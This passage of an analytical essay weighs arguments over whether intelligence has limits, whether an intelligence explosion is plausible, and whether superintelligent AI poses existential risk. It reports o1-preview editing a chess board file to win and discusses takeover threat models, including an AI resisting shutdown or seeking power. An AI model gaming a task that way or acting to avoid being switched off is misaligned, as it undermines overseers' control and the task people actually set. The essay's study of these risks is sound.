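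We can therefore distinguish systems by who extends them. If engineers have to add a new program whenever a new kind of task arrives, the system is a toolbox, however many tools it holds. If the system can recognize that it has no suitable tool and make one, its range is no longer limited to the tools it started with. This is the toolmaker's answer to the comparison of minds with hammers and knives. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a system may build simple tools alone and need help with difficult ones. For example, o3 makes a tool when it writes a simple program to check a fast one, but that program is much easier to make than AlphaFold.

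### What would settle the question?

A fair test would take two copies of the same model and give them equal amounts of further training, one on proteins alone and the other on proteins and many other subjects, then repeat this with larger and larger models. If the specialist's lead on proteins stayed the same or grew, Goldfeder and colleagues would have strong evidence. If it shrank towards zero, or if the broader copy won, that would suggest that breadth does little or no harm to performance on proteins, at least for large models. None of the contests described above worked this way. OpenAI gave o1-ioi training that o1 lacked, and then gave o3 far more computing power than either.

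How long specialized systems keep their lead also matters. If general models usually overtake them within a year or so, as o3 overtook o1-ioi, then a specialized system is a way to get results early, which a hospital or laboratory might still pay for. If general models with access to the same data remain well behind AlphaFold for another decade, some tasks probably do require their own system.

The most informative test would give a broad system a task for which nobody has built a specialized system. Failure would support the view that people supply the generality and machines supply the tools. If the system instead built a program as good as the best human experts could make, and did so in many fields, it would nearly meet the definition of SAI and many definitions of AGI.

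## Does intelligence increase without limit, and do predictions of superintelligence need it to?

A machine that could learn every human trade might still stop improving just above the human level. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker accuses people who fear AI of treating intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency". The phrase combines three claims: intelligence has no upper limit, people are far below any limit there is, and more intelligence always brings more power over the world.

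A skill can have an upper limit that is far above human ability, as chess shows. Most adults have reached the limit at noughts and crosses, since they can always avoid losing. Chess has a limit too, because there are finitely many positions and a perfect player would choose a best move in each, but even world champions are far below it. A perfect chess player might still have no power over anything outside the game.

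### Is there an upper limit?

Kelly argues on The Technium that reason presumably has limits because scientists know of no other physical dimension that is infinite. He lists temperature, speed, space and time as finite, though physicists don't know whether space is. He is probably right about intelligence, because a physical mind has finite memory and time, which limit what it can do. Even Legg and Hutter's formula, which covers every computable environment, has a highest possible score.

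A limit on intelligence could still be very high. When the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published an essay against superintelligence on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, a reader replied that speed has a limit too, the speed of light. A sprinter runs at about 10 metres a second and light travels at about 300 million, so machines can be much faster than people without reaching that limit. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming that anything limited is safe "bounded, therefore harmless". He gives the example of a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still kill someone nearby in a fireproof suit.

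Kelly's better question is why the limit on intelligence couldn't be at the human level or only slightly above it. He offers no evidence that the limit is that low, but his opponents also need some evidence that it is higher.

### How far below the limit are people?

Hoel thinks that improving a mind in one way makes it worse in others. In an essay first published in 2017, he extends the no-free-lunch theorems into a general principle about evolution, engineering and intelligence. He imagines a "superorganism" that outcompetes every other organism in that organism's own habitat. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria in deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but it could not exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He also cites research by Julian Togelius in which no program did well across a range of computer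 games.

This is a good argument against a mind that beats every specialist, but a superintelligence only has to beat people. Also, a mind has to make trade-offs only if it already uses its resources as well as possible. Someone with 100 pounds who has spent only 12 can buy more bread without buying less milk. Hoel's reader suggests that people may be in this position, far from the point where getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

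Hoel has since revised his forecast. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he acknowledges that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see AI as general as human intelligence in his lifetime.

The blogger Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, gives biological reasons to think that people are well below the limit of intelligence. Neurons are noisy, so the brain uses many of them to do one job reliably. Smaller neurons could sit closer together and exchange signals faster, but ours are already near the size at which they would start to fire at random. A larger brain would have longer, slower connections. Evolution also shaped people to get on with their group, which sometimes depends more on being likeable than on being right. Computers have their own problems, such as overheating, but engineers can give them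 more space and energy than a human brain could have.

Kaura also argues that Hoel's trade-offs don't fit the positive correlations between human abilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every brain could face trade-offs even if some people had better brains overall. Similarly, rich people tend to own both bigger houses and bigger cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

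The board game Go is a clearer example. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People had been improving at Go for more than two thousand years, so Yudkowsky infers that the human maximum can be far below what is possible. He sees no good reason why a machine couldn't overtake human methods of reasoning in the same way. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games inside a computer and learn who won each one. Nobody can experiment on economies that way, so the result may not extend to subjects without exact rules and quick feedback.

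### Chollet's argument from situation

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up without human contact never develop human intelligence. He also argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve seemingly unsolvable problems and take over the world.

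Yudkowsky replies that people already do well in situations very different from the ones they evolved for, including on the Moon. He also thinks that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference, but it also partly supports Chollet. A person who grew up alone in a jungle couldn't build a rocket either. People can build rockets because their brains let them learn from one another and they have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. A language model is trained on much of that knowledge, so it doesn't start from scratch like the person in the jungle.

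Chollet also uses the no-free-lunch theorems to deny that there is any general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with an example about predicting coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time. One program always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for this coin but poor for most others. Another program uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss this probability of being heads:

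(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67 percent. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, and after a few hundred tosses of the original coin it does almost as well as the specialist. But if the results repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule will still end up giving heads a chance of about one third on every toss, while a person would notice the pattern and predict each toss correctly.

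Yudkowsky concludes that some predictors are more general than others in our world, where patterns tend to continue. That answers Chollet's use of the theorems, but it doesn't put predictors on a single scale, since a person without pencil and paper might estimate the bias of an ordinary coin less accurately than Laplace's rule does.

### What more thinking cannot do

A mind far above ours might still have trouble turning its intelligence into power. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't make the cells grow faster. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, he says, they would learn nothing new about subatomic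 particles without a collider. Simulations can save time, but only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to check them against reality.

Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, two for thinking and eight for trials. A machine that thought a million times faster would reduce the total to about eight years. If it also chose its trials so well that it needed only half as many, the total would drop to about four. So beyond a certain point, extra speed helps little unless better judgment also reduces the number of experiments.

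Yudkowsky accepts that experience is necessary but objects that this doesn't tell us how much is needed. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments, and guesses, without giving a calculation, that they might progress 50 times as fast.

Protein folding has since provided some evidence for both sides. In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky named it as a problem that a superhuman mind might solve. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict many protein shapes that would have taken months or years of laboratory work to determine. But it could do so only because DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that researchers had worked out by experiment over half a century.

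Chaos sets another limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, and 60 days further ahead requires them to be about a billion times as accurate. Thinking can't replace the missing measurements. But we can often control things we can't predict. A pilot doesn't need to forecast every gust of wind, because she can correct the plane's course as she flies.

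Some problems also require a minimum number of steps. In reply to Kaura, a reader gave the example of sorting a list. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing two at a time needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. For other problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts think there isn't one. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through a particular set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Worst cases may be rare in practice. These limits also apply to people, and they are not evidence that people are close to reaching them.

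### METR's time horizon

Later measurements make it possible to test one of Kelly's claims. He wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially by any measure. He accepted that the resources devoted to AI were growing exponentially, but said its performance was not.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has since published a measure that does grow exponentially. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model itself can work.

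In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon thus grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days across all models since 2019, and 89 days for those since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for 80 percent success was doubling about every four months.

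METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. In May 2026, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It will need longer tasks to find out whether the trend has continued.

Kelly's claim that no measure shows exponential growth is no longer true. It may have been true when he made it, since METR's series begins two years later.

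But being able to finish longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If the chance is 8.3 percent, the model will finish an eight-hour task half the time. If it falls to 4.2 percent, the model will finish a 16-hour task half the time. Halving the error rate has doubled the length of task the model can finish half the time, but few people would call it twice as intelligent. A long task can also be easier than a short one. Copying out a telephone directory takes days, while a mathematician might need only an hour to find a proof that most people could never find.

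Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that AI rises one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. If each doubling of METR's horizon counts as one level, levels have arrived at a fairly steady rate. METR's trend is good evidence that models are getting better quickly at software tasks, but it can't show that intelligence itself is doubling.

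### What an intelligence explosion requires

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon (2021) quote in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

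The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that intelligence works this way. As Hoel reports, Chiang points out that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has ever raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100. But engineers can redesign and retrain an AI model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Hoel doesn't accept Chiang's argument either, although he agrees with the conclusion.

Good's argument doesn't require an infinite scale of intelligence, and self-improvement doesn't guarantee unlimited growth. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some test of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each later machine improves on the last by half as much as the one before, the scores will be 115, 117.5 and so on, and will never reach 120. If each improvement is as large as the last, the scores will rise without limit, but only at a steady pace unless each new machine takes less time to build. An intelligence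 explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder and how much time a better designer saves.

Chollet thinks that improvements in intelligence quickly get harder to make. He says that science already improves its own tools, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even with far more people working on it. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions, and he gives the growth of the world economy as an example of exponential progress. Neither is a close comparison to AI improving itself, because scientists can't copy themselves or think faster, and much of the economy's growth came from having more people and machines. Measuring the returns directly would require finding out how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it.

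The dispute about general-purpose mechanisms may matter most for whether machine intelligence would grow suddenly or gradually. One reader of Kaura's essay argued that a sudden explosion is plausible if intelligence comes from one simple algorithm, but much less so if it comes from many specialized parts. In that second case, engineers would have to improve the parts separately, so progress would be gradual and spread across many systems. Kaura argues, however, that even steady growth could eventually produce machines that people can't understand or control.

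### What arguments about AI risk require

Pinker rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In an exchange with the political writer Richard Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who believe in the threat build a long chain of dubious assumptions, each of which "exponentiates our ignorance". Hanania had suggested to him that debates about *g* might have led people to imagine intelligence as a single line running through animals and machines.

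The number of assumptions in an argument matters less than how likely each one is. If five independent assumptions each have a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the figure is 59 percent. Refuting one argument for a danger also doesn't show that there is no danger, because it may arise in other ways.

A system that planned, did research and persuaded people much better than we can might be dangerous even if it wrote bad poetry. Russell used chimpanzees to make this point, and Kaura uses tardigrades, tiny animals that are hardier than people but couldn't stop us from clearing them from a square kilometre. Some who warn about superintelligence set a higher standard than the warning requires. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a superintelligence is better than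 the best human at every mental task.

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for the danger fails because it uses two meanings of "intelligence". They state it in three steps:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the premise about control is true of general intelligence, which can do everything people can do and more. The premise about goals, known as the orthogonality thesis, seems true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But people can reflect on their goals and change them, so a general intelligence presumably could too. And a purely instrumental intelligence such as AlphaGo can beat anyone at Go without being a threat, because it has no information about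 anything but the board.

To be dangerous, a Go program would have to think beyond the game. It might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work this out would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough. The machine could consider giving up Go, but it would judge the idea by its current goal, and giving up Go would usually mean winning fewer games. It could also understand that killing people is wrong by human standards and not care. Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey, though he doubts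 that there are.

A person can understand morality without acting on it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand trust and honesty very well and use that knowledge to cheat people. In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a strong engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes gave itself a winning position by editing the file that recorded the board. The model looked outside the game for a way to win, and its ability to discuss fair play didn't stop it. Little was at stake and the instruction was simply to win, so this is only weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. But it counts against the idea that a machine able to think beyond a game would also come to care about playing fairly.

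Häggström also accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He uses "increasing an agent's intelligence" to mean improving the agent without making it worse on any dimension. His argument therefore doesn't depend on intelligence having a single scale.

Pinker can't easily adopt Müller and Cannon's objection, because he also believes that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He argues that people who expect AI to seek power confuse intelligence with motivation. His opponents reply that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it might seek power as a means even if nobody gave it that goal. Pinker's view is easier to defend if engineers can reliably limit what a machine will do to reach its goal, but his opponents doubt that they can.

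Hanania raises a different objection in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, where he calls himself a complete novice on AI. He argues that each increase in intelligence may add less power than the one before. His example is the question of how the United States could bring democracy to China. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), he says that a person with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than a person with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. The problem may be too hard, like predicting the size of the world economy in 2250.

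His readers objected that an AI wouldn't have to rise through ordinary politics, since killing is easier than control. They are right that destroying something usually takes less knowledge than running it. But killing everyone would still require materials, equipment and a way to act in the physical world, and it might require months of experiments that people could notice. The power an AI gained from its intelligence would depend partly on how much access people had already given it.
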